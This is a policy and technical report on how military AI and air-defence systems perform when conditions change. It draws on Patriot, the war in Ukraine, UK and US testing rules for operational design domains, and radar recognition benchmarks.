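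The crews had changed as well. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The emphasis on missiles followed the failure at Dhahran in 1991, and it probably made crews better at intercepting missiles but worse at tracking aircraft, which they needed to do in 2003.

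At Dhahran, a limit on running time would have kept the battery out of the dangerous condition. In 2003, crews could not avoid friendly aircraft because they were there to defend coalition forces. The board instead recommended more operator control, better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides deliberately change conditions to defeat each other's systems, whereas Iraqi forces did not cause Patriot's rounding error or choose the coalition's air traffic. Jamming is the clearest example. In 2023, radio-controlled attack drones mainly used frequency bands at 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025, the range had spread to between 300 and 1,200 MHz, Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that included 38 interviews. Forces needed many more jammers to cover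 the wider range, and gaps remained along the front.

Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable then removed the radio link. Kostiuk and colleagues date their emergence to 2024 and the wider use of machine learning to 2025. *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones grew from about 20 per cent to 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses. This is an extreme form of domain drift for a jammer, since these drones have no radio link to disrupt.

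Opponents can also exploit what a drone does when it loses its link. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), an officer describes Russian drones that turned back to the last place with a stable signal. His unit switched its jammer on and off so that a drone would keep turning back and advancing until it ran out of fuel.

A countermeasure may change which conditions matter. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has found that a recent version of Russia's Geran-4 drone carries a navigation system that compares the ground below with stored images. Such a drone can navigate without satellite signals, but snow or smoke might now affect it more than a jammer does. An accurate description of its domain would now have to include the appearance of the ground.

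Interceptor drones show how an opponent can make a design requirement outdated. In April 2024, the Ukrainian state defence-technology cluster Brave1 asked developers for drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h and at heights of up to 1,500 m, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Developers exceeded this requirement, and Ukraine eventually intercepted about 90 per cent of propeller-driven Shahed attack drones, which fly at under 200 km/h. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones that fly at 240 to 500 km/h. Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting and Ukrainian military data, reports about 450 launches of these drones in June 2026 and 2,850 in August. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* reports about 3,200 for September.

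Ukraine tested faster interceptors in July, but several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed. Crews could still catch some jet drones when the drones slowed to manoeuvre. Russia responded with onboard systems that detect an approaching object and speed the drone up. Ukrainian crews have also attacked jet drones head-on, which lets a slower interceptor reach a faster target. An air force commander said this technique still needed work.

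*Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that by early October jet drones were getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences. Three weeks later, *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Ukraine was intercepting a larger share of them, but that this depended on Starlink, a commercial satellite service.

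Interception rates can be a poor guide to adaptation. *Iskander* (2025), from the London defence institute RUSI, analyses Russian ballistic missile attacks on Ukraine. It puts Ukraine's interception rate at 15 per cent from January 2025 to the summer, 37 per cent from June to September, and 17 per cent from 1 to 24 October. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) cites *Financial Times* figures that show a sharper fall, from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives 40 to 50 per cent for the summer and less than 20 per cent afterwards.

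These figures all show a decline but not its cause. During the summer, Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in 36 of 50 attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six engagements, so one good night could greatly change a monthly rate. Some missiles also struck places that no Patriot battery was defending.

RUSI considers it plausible that Russia made the missile's path steeper and improved its decoys. A steeper path would make the missile arrive faster, and its capacity to manoeuvre grows with the square of its speed. Better decoys might confuse the interceptor's radar. RUSI finds larger salvos a less convincing explanation, partly because Ukraine seems to have done better against larger groups of these missiles. The Ukrainian Air Force pointed to missiles approaching from several directions, which a single radar cannot cover.

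Evidence for camouflage against recognition software comes more from demonstrations than from combat. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* cites work by a US Army laboratory in which stickers on vehicles prevented an AI model from identifying them as military targets. An opponent can also damage the system that the domain describes, and a defence that loses one of its radars is no longer the system that testers approved. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Russian forces increasingly use drones to seek out jammers, radars and drone pilots.

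### How fast is the cycle?

Claims about the speed of adaptation tend to be stronger than the dated evidence supports. Open Forum's *Brains v brutality* says that new battlefield technologies lasted about seven months in service in 2022 and barely four to six weeks by early 2025. Analysts cited by CEPA, a US policy institute, put the development cycle at a few weeks, and Molloy also writes of innovation cycles of weeks. The officer in The Kyiv Independent says that his unit's ability to bring down a type of drone can disappear overnight. These are estimates and recollections, and they depend on what counts as a new technology, since changing a frequency may take an evening but replacing a propeller with a jet engine requires a factory.

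The changes with known dates took longer. Kostiuk and colleagues divide four years of wartime drone development into eight phases, averaging six months each, though they chose the divisions themselves. Russia's monthly launches of jet drones rose about sixfold between June and August 2026. Less than four months passed between Ukraine's unsuccessful interceptor test in July and the report of better interception rates in late October. The launch counts come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in how others see the threat, but they can be compared from month to month.

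A cycle of several months is still short compared with the time needed to approve and supply equipment. A co-inventor of a mobile drone-repair workshop told Open Forum that certification took nine months in 2023, although his team had written the criteria. The jamming officer waited ten or eleven months for twelve units of a device when he needed about 150. With delays this long, a force could finish testing a countermeasure after its opponent has changed methods.

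### When the opponent chooses the conditions

An adversary causes a deeper problem than a change of season because test results predict later performance only if the tested conditions resemble those to come. Let p(c) be the proportion of tests in condition c, and f(c) the system's failure rate in that condition. The average failure rate that the tests estimate is

R(p) = Σ p(c) f(c)

In use, an opponent can replace p with another set of proportions, q. The failure rate then becomes R(q) = Σ q(c) f(c), which may be as high as the largest f(c) among the conditions the opponent can bring about.

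Suppose a classifier always fails in one rare condition, which comes up in 0.5 per cent of random tests, and never fails elsewhere, so its average failure rate is 0.5 per cent. Testers run the 299 random tests needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. They have a 22 per cent chance of never drawing the rare condition, because 0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.22. In that case their claim would be true, but the classifier would still fail every time against an opponent who had found the condition and kept using it.

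Opponents can find such conditions. In October 2026, Ukrainian border guards told ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, that Russian forces send single drones along different routes to learn where Ukrainians shoot them down, then send jet drones along the routes they have tested. The guards also said that Russian drones that used to fly at 1,000 m now fly at 60 m, where radar does not detect them. In effect, the Russians are testing the air defence, and they can exploit a failure as soon as they find one.

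Standard statistical guarantees rest on the assumption that future cases come independently from the same distribution as the test cases. An opponent who acts on earlier results changes the proportions of different kinds of cases and makes each new case depend on what happened before, so neither part of the assumption holds. Weather can also change the proportions, but a classifier's poor performance in fog does not make fog more frequent.

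Success can also cause drift. Ukraine's interceptors were designed for propeller-driven drones and stopped a high proportion of them, which gave Russia a reason to build faster ones. Good results in a demonstrated domain may therefore make that domain irrelevant sooner.

Past tests retain some value if there are limits on what the opponent can do. Suppose the opponent can make no condition more than k times as common as it was in the tests, so that q(c) ≤ k p(c) for every condition. Then

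R(q) ≤ k R(p)

If fog made up 5 per cent of the tests and the enemy now moves only in fog, k is 20, provided that the mix of other conditions within fog stays the same. A failure rate that testers had shown to be below 1 per cent could then be as high as 20 per cent. If a condition was absent from the tests, its share of them, p(c), is zero, and no finite k can limit the failure rate. This would have been the case for an interceptor facing a drone at 400 km/h if developers had tested it only against slower targets.

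Opponents can change the conditions only so far, because each change usually means giving something up. A steeper path would shorten an Iskander's range, for instance. Russia also still launches ordinary Shaheds alongside the jet drones, so Ukraine's evidence about slower targets still applies to part of each attack. The border guards who spoke to ERR had shot down 15 targets the previous day with interceptors they had used since the spring.

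## What do defence rules require?

British and American rules both require a force to work out where an AI system can operate, test it there, watch for changes once it is in service, and test again when something changes. They mostly let the people running each programme decide quantities such as the number of tests and the interval between checks. The UK sets out its duties in one directive that uses the term ODD, while the US spreads similar duties over several documents, which use other terms.

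### The British directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 applies to systems ranging from target recognition in surveillance to large language models in personnel work. It excludes common office tools whose output carries little risk. In the directive, "must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as they can. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024. The ministry has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

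The main duties on the ODD are:

| Duty | Paragraph | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Define the approved ODD clearly | 177 | Must |
| Test across the ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases | 170 | Must |
| Demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the ODD | 171 | Must |
| Give evidence that the tests suffice, such as metrics on coverage of the ODD | 173 | Should |
| Monitor the operational environment | 179 | Must |
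| Monitor the AI's performance | 180 | Must |
| After an update, test both existing and new behaviour | 172 | Must |
| Include excursions beyond the ODD in risk analyses | 193 | Should |
| Assure behaviour in excursions that people could reasonably expect | 209 | Must |

Suppose the approved ODD of the vehicle-spotting drone is daylight, in clear weather or rain, up to 2 km from the target. Testers must check the drone across the whole ODD, including its limits, so they need some flights at 2 km in heavy rain as dusk approaches. They must also show that the drone behaves safely in fog, which is outside the ODD. It may be enough for the drone to warn the operator and stop reporting, since it does not have to recognise vehicles in fog.

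The developers' requirements must describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data. Requirements that list permitted weather must therefore also record how often each kind appears in the data. Risk owners and operators must receive a clear description of the context, and the project must have measures to limit the system's behaviour. These limits can concern place, time or function, so a map drawn for a single flight would count.

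The rules are not entirely consistent about AI in digital systems, such as planning software. Paragraph 38 only recommends that teams identify its ODD, but paragraph 177 makes a defined ODD compulsory without exempting digital systems. A cautious team would follow the stricter paragraph. The ministry warns that mistakes in digital systems may be more subtle because their output is typically not physical. For example, planning software could give a wrong recommendation that looks plausible.

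Teams that buy a civilian drone or robot must identify the "military delta" in its ODD, the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those it will meet in military use. They must then test how much its performance drops. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have enough information to understand the risk. That information should include the model's assumptions, known weaknesses and ODD.

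The directive requires monitoring of both the surroundings and the performance, which is useful because either check can miss a problem that the other would find. If fog rolls in, a check of the surroundings can show that the drone has left its ODD before it makes any mistakes. If the enemy issues a new kind of camouflage net, the surroundings may look normal, and analysts would have to compare the drone's reports with other evidence to learn that it was failing to detect vehicles.

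Tests after an update must cover existing behaviour, partly to rule out catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples destroys something the model had already learned. Teams must also show that the AI still performs well after "substantive" changes to the system that hosts it. The ministry gives a new processor or operating system as examples but does not define the term. Patriot's partly updated time conversion suggests that a change that looks minor may matter a great deal.

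The ministry notes that adversaries may cause excursions in many defence applications. In those cases, teams must consider carefully how the system should fail, for instance whether it should stop safely or keep working. Teams must assure the system's behaviour during excursions, but the directive only recommends that they include excursions in their risk analyses.

### How binding are the British duties?

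The requirements marked "must" in JSP 936 are not absolute. In the cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The directive also allows tailoring, where a team departs from a requirement that does not suit a particular application, if the team assesses and manages the added risk. Older AI still in use only has to align with the requirements as far as possible.

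This flexibility is reasonable because a rule that banned every system with incomplete evidence would ban most trained models, and some of those may be safer than what they replace. The risk is that tailoring becomes routine. If a team drops the requirement to test at the boundary because test flights in heavy rain are expensive, the approved domain may still include heavy rain. The paperwork would then be in order, but the system would be approved for heavy rain without evidence that it works there.

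Paragraph 177 does not name the person who approves an ODD, but the directive sets approval levels for ethical risk, based on the risk that remains after mitigation. One of the ministry's main organisations, such as a single service, can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-level body, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. Teams must repeat the ethical risk assessment when a material change in scope suggests a different overall risk. Planners who want to use the vehicle-spotting drone at night must therefore first judge whether that is a material change, and their judgement determines how senior the next decision-maker will be.

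The rule for a system already in use is firmer. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Staff need defined bounds to apply this rule, but the directive only recommends that requirements include meaningful measures of acceptable performance in operation.

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have suitable assurance. Each organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. As of November 2024, the ministry had issued only preliminary guidance on the officers' role and a trial template for model cards (short documents that describe a model's uses and limits), and it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs. The statements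 cover ethics in general, and a board could submit one without counting how often its systems had left their approved domains.

Contracts may be a more practical obstacle. A force needs the old test data to repeat tests after an update, and it also needs the training data to retrain a model. The directive only recommends that teams consider access to data and algorithms throughout a system's life when they write contracts. A team that neglects this could be required to retest a system without having the right to use the material it needs.

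### Fixed models in military aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, gives more specific advice in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025). The notice recommends that early applications of machine learning use models that remain fixed during integration and use, within a defined ODD. It also advises developers to choose the most appropriate training method, such as learning from large, high-quality sets of labelled examples. The notice is guidance, and it covers safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The drone's vehicle classifier would probably fall outside this scope if it only sent reports to an operator, but inside it if its output also steered the drone.

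Keeping the model fixed removes one cause of boundary changes, because test results still apply to the model in flight. The authority expects significant certification challenges for systems that perform safety-related functions and keep adapting in use.

The authority also suggests limiting a model's behaviour with safety monitors built by traditional methods. For example, a conventional program could reject any steering command that would bank the aircraft by more than 30°. Engineers would then not have to show that the model never gives such a command, but they would still have to deal with wrong commands within the limit.

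A fixed model cannot adapt to a new decoy, so someone has to replace the model. In Ukraine, opponents have changed their equipment within months, so a fixed model could be out of date less than a year after its approval. This seems acceptable for flight controls, since an aircraft's aerodynamics do not change when the enemy changes its equipment. It is a bigger problem for target recognition. A force can reduce the problem by keeping the model fixed during each mission and replacing it between missions, but then it has to test every replacement.

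For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, the depth of scrutiny depends on the risk to life, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its intended use. An adaptive system of this kind would probably lack some of the evidence needed for assurance, and the authority mentions manual overrides and kill switches as possible ways to compensate. If no suitable standard for AI exists, applicants must still gather evidence from trials, tests and analysis, and keep looking for evidence that the system is unsafe.

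### The American rules

US rules distinguish developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system, from operational testing, in which trained operators use it in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Instruction 5000.98, 2024) requires operational tests of all kinds of equipment to cover the full range of natural and man-made environments, including relevant extreme conditions, and the threats expected during a programme's life.

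The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds duties for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09 regulates autonomy in weapons. The department also gives advice on developmental testing in two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The second reproduces the directive's rules on testing.

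| Document | Date and status | Nearest term for the domain | After fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023; the department still presented it as current policy in September 2025 | Operational environment | Test changes for damage to safety features; monitor for changes that call for more tests |
| Manual 5000.101 | In effect from 9 December 2024 | Operating envelope, operational space | Plan monitoring, set triggers for new tests, detect data drift |
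| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | February 2025; advice | Concept of employment (how the force plans to use the system) | Keep validating systems that learn or change often |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025; advice | Performance envelope, operational envelope | Monitor continuously, repeat realistic tests, use red teams that try to make the system fail |

The US Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes the envelope as the conditions and combinations in which a system "is expected to perform". This is close to the designed domain D, whereas the British approved ODD combines demonstrated performance with permission. An American tester who reports that a system works "across its envelope" may therefore mean something different from a British tester who reports that it works "across its approved ODD". Partners who share a system would benefit from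 exchanging the actual lists of conditions.

An autonomous weapon must pass a separate review before it can be fielded. Directive 3000.09 defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve it before formal development begins and again before fielding. Both reviews include the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so it is easier to identify who approves these weapons than who approves a British ODD.

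The directive treats changes to a fielded system partly as changes in its operating states. A loitering weapon might have five: transit, search, track, attack and return. A state transition matrix records which state can follow which. With five states, the matrix has 25 entries, including those in which the weapon stays in the same state. Adding a sixth state, such as waiting on the ground, raises the number to 36. Testers must examine the new state as directed by the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. Retesting the whole system makes sense because the waiting state could be harmless in itself but allow the weapon to resume an attack after civilians have arrived.

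The directive also requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The tests must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorised parties. The owner may therefore need to retest a weapon even if its software has not changed, for example when an enemy starts moving launchers in civilian lorries.

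Another provision requires testing to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Developers can reconcile this with the British advice on fixed models by retraining the model on the ground and leaving it unchanged in the air. The force then needs to test models as quickly as it retrains them. A team that can retrain a model overnight but needs six weeks to test it will have a new tested model every six weeks at best.

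### What the American manual adds

In the manual, the US Department of Defense is more precise than the UK about what must exist before a system enters service. The programme manager must write a post-deployment plan that includes the criteria for triggering new tests. The overall test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in design or environment, and list the measures of effectiveness that testers will need to re-evaluate as the system and the threat evolve. Test organisations must support monitoring of the fielded system, with features such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version, and must make it possible to detect data drift in time.

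Under the rules on test data, testers also keep an independent dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data, and they do not show it to the developers. It contains familiar kinds of cases as well as new ones from outside the training distribution, and it grows over time. JSP 936 also requires separate verification data, but only recommends collecting them separately from the training data. The difference matters if a developer films one convoy and divides the pictures between training and testing. Even with no pictures in common, both sets would show the same trucks, road and afternoon light, so a good score could be weak evidence of how the system would perform on another convoy.

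The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well a user can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope, including when the system leaves the expected performance envelope. In such a test, testers could have asked Patriot crews in 1991 when they would restart the system, and the answers would probably have shown how vague the Army's warning was.

The manual covers less technology than the British directive. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department plans to update it when test procedures for these are more mature. The US Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems likewise leaves the specific problems of testing generative AI to later editions. Other US rules still apply to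 the excluded systems, but the manual's detailed duties on drift, triggers and independent data do not. The UK has included large language models from the start, but under the same general duties as any other AI.

US and British rules also handle exceptions differently. For programmes on the department's oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews and approves deviations from the manual. British teams can tailor JSP 936 after assessing the risk. This is faster but leaves more of the decision with people who want the project to succeed.

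### Use beyond the original purpose

Armed forces have often used equipment for tasks its designers did not intend, and the US Department of Defense treats this "mission evolution" as a separate challenge. Its examples are an aircraft built for surveillance in a minor conflict that must now fly without satellite navigation, and a ground vehicle designed for American roads that must drive on the left in the UK. The department sees a risk that commanders will use a system where it does not work, or leave a useful one idle because retesting is too slow.

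It advises forces to continue testing a system after accepting it. Complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and many of the most serious failures are very rare. Fielded systems also produce evidence that a test range cannot, because they are used by real operators, in real weather and sometimes against a real enemy. Continued testing costs money and may disrupt operations. It also means some failures will first appear in service, which is easier to accept for the vehicle-spotting drone than for a weapon.

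The guidebook also summarises a political declaration on military AI that the US State Department issued in 2023 and that 58 states had endorsed by September 2025. Under the declaration, military AI should have explicit, well-defined uses, and states should test it within those uses throughout its life. The states that had not endorsed it include Russia, China, India and Pakistan. A force that follows the declaration may therefore face opponents who have made no such commitment, and it cannot assume that their systems will stay within any declared domain.

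### How much testing is enough?

The UK and US governments both require testing across a system's whole domain but acknowledge that nobody can test all of it. JSP 936 requires demonstration across the ODD, but the UK's Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test for correct performance in all foreseeable operating conditions. The US instruction requires testing across the full spectrum of environments, but the US Department of Defense finds that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its guidebook on autonomous systems puts the number of possible combinations of conditions and scenarios in the billions to trillions. At a thousand runs per second, simulating a trillion combinations would take about 32 years.

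The requirements make sense only if testing "across" the ODD means testing a sample of conditions and making an argument about the rest. That leaves open how large the sample should be. For the vehicle-spotting drone, four flights could include every value of every attribute at least once, but covering every combination of values would take thousands. A team could describe either approach, or pairwise coverage, as testing across the ODD, and JSP 936 does not specify which is right. Because coverage metrics are only recommended, a team might not have to report which it chose.

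The US Department of Defense goes somewhat further. Its testers must define criteria for adequate testing, and the manual suggests comparing the test data with the training data and with the operational environment. One suggested measure is whether the data contain the combinations of features found in the field, but the manual sets no minimum score. The general instruction also directs planners to use risk assessments to find a "defensible scope" for testing, which may be much smaller than a full spectrum.

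A universal minimum for test coverage would probably be a mistake, because a drone that counts lorries does not need the same evidence as one that attacks them. Requiring each programme to report its coverage to the people who approve and use the system would still help. A commander who knows that the tests covered pairs of conditions but not sets of three can at least be careful when fog, woods and netting occur together.

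### What counts as acceptable?

The UK Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system in proportion to the reliance placed on it. JSP 936 contains no scale of dependability, and the Ministry leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Where AI replaces an existing method that performed acceptably, a team may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent".

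Software that performs better "globally" can still perform worse in some conditions. Suppose analysts misidentify 6 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 10 per cent in fog, while new software misidentifies 3 per cent and 20 per cent. If a tenth of the vehicles are seen in fog, the software's overall error rate is 4.7 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the analysts, even though its error rate in fog is twice theirs. That might be acceptable in civilian use, but in defence an opponent can choose to move in fog, so a comparison for each important condition would be a safer basis for approval.

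### How often should anyone check?

The directive requires monitoring the environment at a "contextually appropriate rate" and performance at an appropriate rate. The right interval depends on how quickly a change can cause harm. At Dhahran, Patriot would have lost track of a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running, so a daily check of the running time could have come too late. A drone leaving its permitted area at 20 metres per second could travel 200 metres past the edge between checks made every ten seconds.

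Performance usually takes longer to check than surroundings because someone has to find out whether the system's answers were correct. Suppose the vehicle-spotting drone normally gets 5 per cent of its reports wrong, and analysts can verify ten reports a day. They decide to suspend it if they find six or more mistakes in 50 reports. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, they have about a 38 per cent chance of noticing in the first five days. Suspending the drone after four mistakes would raise this to about 75 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of suspending a drone that was working normally from about 4 per cent to 24 per cent.

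The choice between these limits depends on whether a missed change or a needless suspension does more damage, which is a military judgement as much as a statistical one. The rules are right not to fix a single number, but they could reasonably require each programme to record its chosen interval, its limit and the chance of missing a change of a given size.

The duty to assure a system for excursions that people could "reasonably" expect has a similar gap. A drone maker can expect fog, and probably jamming, but whether it should have expected a particular new decoy may become clear only after the decoy has worked. The US Department of Defense partly addresses this by requiring operational testers to use the latest intelligence, but intelligence about a countermeasure may arrive after the test. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the list of expected excursions and able to add to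 it while the system is in service.

The American requirement to write down triggers for new tests in advance seems the most useful of these duties, because the decision about when to retest is made before a commander needs the system and has a reason to keep using it. If eight hours' continuous running had been a written trigger before the attack on Dhahran, operators would have had to act on the Israeli data on Patriot's range gate by testing or restarting the system. But someone would first have had to recognise that running time needed a limit.

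## How much does performance fall when conditions change?

Performance can fall by a few percentage points or by more than 70, depending on which condition changes. In recent tests of software that recognises vehicles in radar images, accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points when the radar frequency changed and by 74 when the surroundings were unfamiliar. The most complete published comparisons are for radar, but studies of thermal and aerial cameras also find large losses. Two accounts from the US military report large losses too, although neither explains how the testers reached its figures.

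### Radar images under changed conditions

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of such pictures for recognising vehicles. It contains about 97,000 pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, with each picture in two formats.

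The team trained ten models under some conditions and tested them under others. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that two of these models identified correctly. ConvNeXt is a general-purpose network that first learned from ordinary photographs, and SARATR-X first learned from about 180,000 radar images. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

| What changed | Training | Test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
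|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All conditions | All conditions | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Frequency band | X band | Ku band | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | One setting | Three others | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) | 15° | 30° | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Depression angle | 15° | 45° | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| Depression angle | 15° | 60° | 21.3 | 20.5 |
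| Direction the vehicle faces, relative to the radar | 0–60° | 60–360° | 21.1 | 26.4 |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 |

None of the ten models scored above 34 per cent in new scenes or above 29 per cent on vehicles facing new directions. The second result is a problem for military users because the enemy crew chooses which way a parked vehicle faces, and the radar operator can change the viewing angle only by flying around it.

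Comparing the other rows with the 96 per cent in the first row probably overstates the losses caused by changed conditions, for two reasons. The models in the first row were trained on about 68,000 pictures, and those in the other rows on 19,000 to 28,000. Liu and colleagues also split the first row's pictures at random, so nearly identical views of the same vehicle could appear in both the training and test sets.

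*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a preprint with public code, gives a cleaner comparison of scenes. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the same two simple scenes. The resulting model scored 96.8 per cent on held-out pictures from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on pictures from the city, factory and woodland.

### How much of the score comes from the background?

A model can score well on a benchmark without receiving any picture of the vehicle. The clearest example is MSTAR, a collection of military vehicle images from the 1990s. Models have scored close to 99 per cent under its standard operating condition for several years. Shaya measured 99.1 per cent for both ConvNeXt and SARATR-X.

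Shaya then blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 picture, in both training and testing. This removed the vehicle and left a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. ConvNeXt still identified the vehicle type in 73.3 per cent of the pictures and SARATR-X in 79.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers have known since 2004 that such models can rely on the background. Shaya cites later work by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent after they swapped the backgrounds in the test pictures.

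MSTAR's extended conditions are a harder test, but most of the public images were taken at 15° and 17°, and some vehicle types have no images at steeper angles. A score at 30° or 45° therefore covers fewer vehicle types than the standard score. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

The newer collection has the same weakness. Shaya repeated the test of new scenes with different parts of the picture visible:

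| What the model received | Familiar scenes (%) | New scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7 | 30.8 |

Removing most of the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background had caused some of the 74-point loss. It may also account for some of the remaining loss, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box only 45, which leaves about two thirds of the square's area for the surrounding ground. Buildings and trees can also change how the vehicle itself appears, by hiding it or by producing echoes that overlap it in the picture.

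If the developers of the vehicle-spotting drone filmed every tank on a gravel training ground and every lorry in a concrete depot, the system might score well mostly by distinguishing gravel from concrete, and they might not notice.

### What an unfamiliar angle costs

Shaya also trained models on every combination of the four depression angles, using 230 pictures per vehicle type each time. Models trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. At other angles, accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 per cent at a distance of 15°, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°.

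An aircraft can cross such a gap quickly. At a height of 500 m, it sees a vehicle 1,870 m ahead at a depression angle of 15°. If it flew towards the vehicle at 50 metres per second, then 27 seconds later the vehicle would be 500 m ahead and the angle would be 45°.

Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. A model trained only at 30° scored 71.0 per cent at 45°. When Shaya replaced half of its training pictures with pictures taken at 15°, the score fell to 63.9 per cent. Adding more pictures at one angle also had limited value. Liu and colleagues used more than twice as many pictures at 15° as Shaya, and their model scored about 9 percentage points higher at 30° but no better at 60° (21.3 per cent, compared with Shaya's 22.4). This comparison is rough because the two studies also used different training settings.

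Armed forces will often have pictures of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only one. Shaya simulated this with 30 vehicle types that had training pictures at both 15° and 60°, and ten that had them only at 15°. At 60°, accuracy on those ten types was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training pictures at 60°. The extra pictures of other vehicles lowered accuracy because the network assigned 89.5 per cent of the pictures of the ten types to one of the other 30. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6 per cent, so a user might have concluded that the model worked tolerably at 60°.

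Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications. The published results count the labels the network chose but give no confidence scores, so they are better evidence of misidentification than of confidence.

### Thermal and aerial cameras

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares how well drone detectors work on thermal images from the dataset they were trained on and from a different one. On a dataset called CST, 3 per cent of alarms were false for a detector trained on CST, compared with 76 per cent for a detector trained on different data. Some detectors missed more than half of the drones even in familiar conditions.

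Some failures were caused by the thermal camera's automatic gain control, which adjusts the contrast of the picture. A sudden adjustment could make the detector lose track of a drone and fail to find it again. An operational design domain that lists only weather, terrain and light would not include this condition.

*WiSE-OD* (2025) measures how digital disturbances affect detection in thermal images. Five versions of a detector scored between 66 and 82 out of 100 on the original images. With digital snow added, they scored between 8 and 15, and with motion blur between 25 and 54. These tests show that the detectors are fragile, but they don't predict performance in a real winter, because real snow also changes the ground temperature that a thermal camera records.

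*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) sets up a camouflage test with 15 types of military vehicle and only 24 training pictures of each. Seven of the types also appear in test pictures under branches, nets or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. The pictures come from the web and mostly show vehicles close up, from the ground. The vehicles remain easy to see, so the difficulty is telling similar types apart. A drone 2 km away would have to find the vehicle first, so this kind of test probably understates how much camouflage would reduce the drone's performance. The multi-spectral part has only 69 pictures, so a score of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

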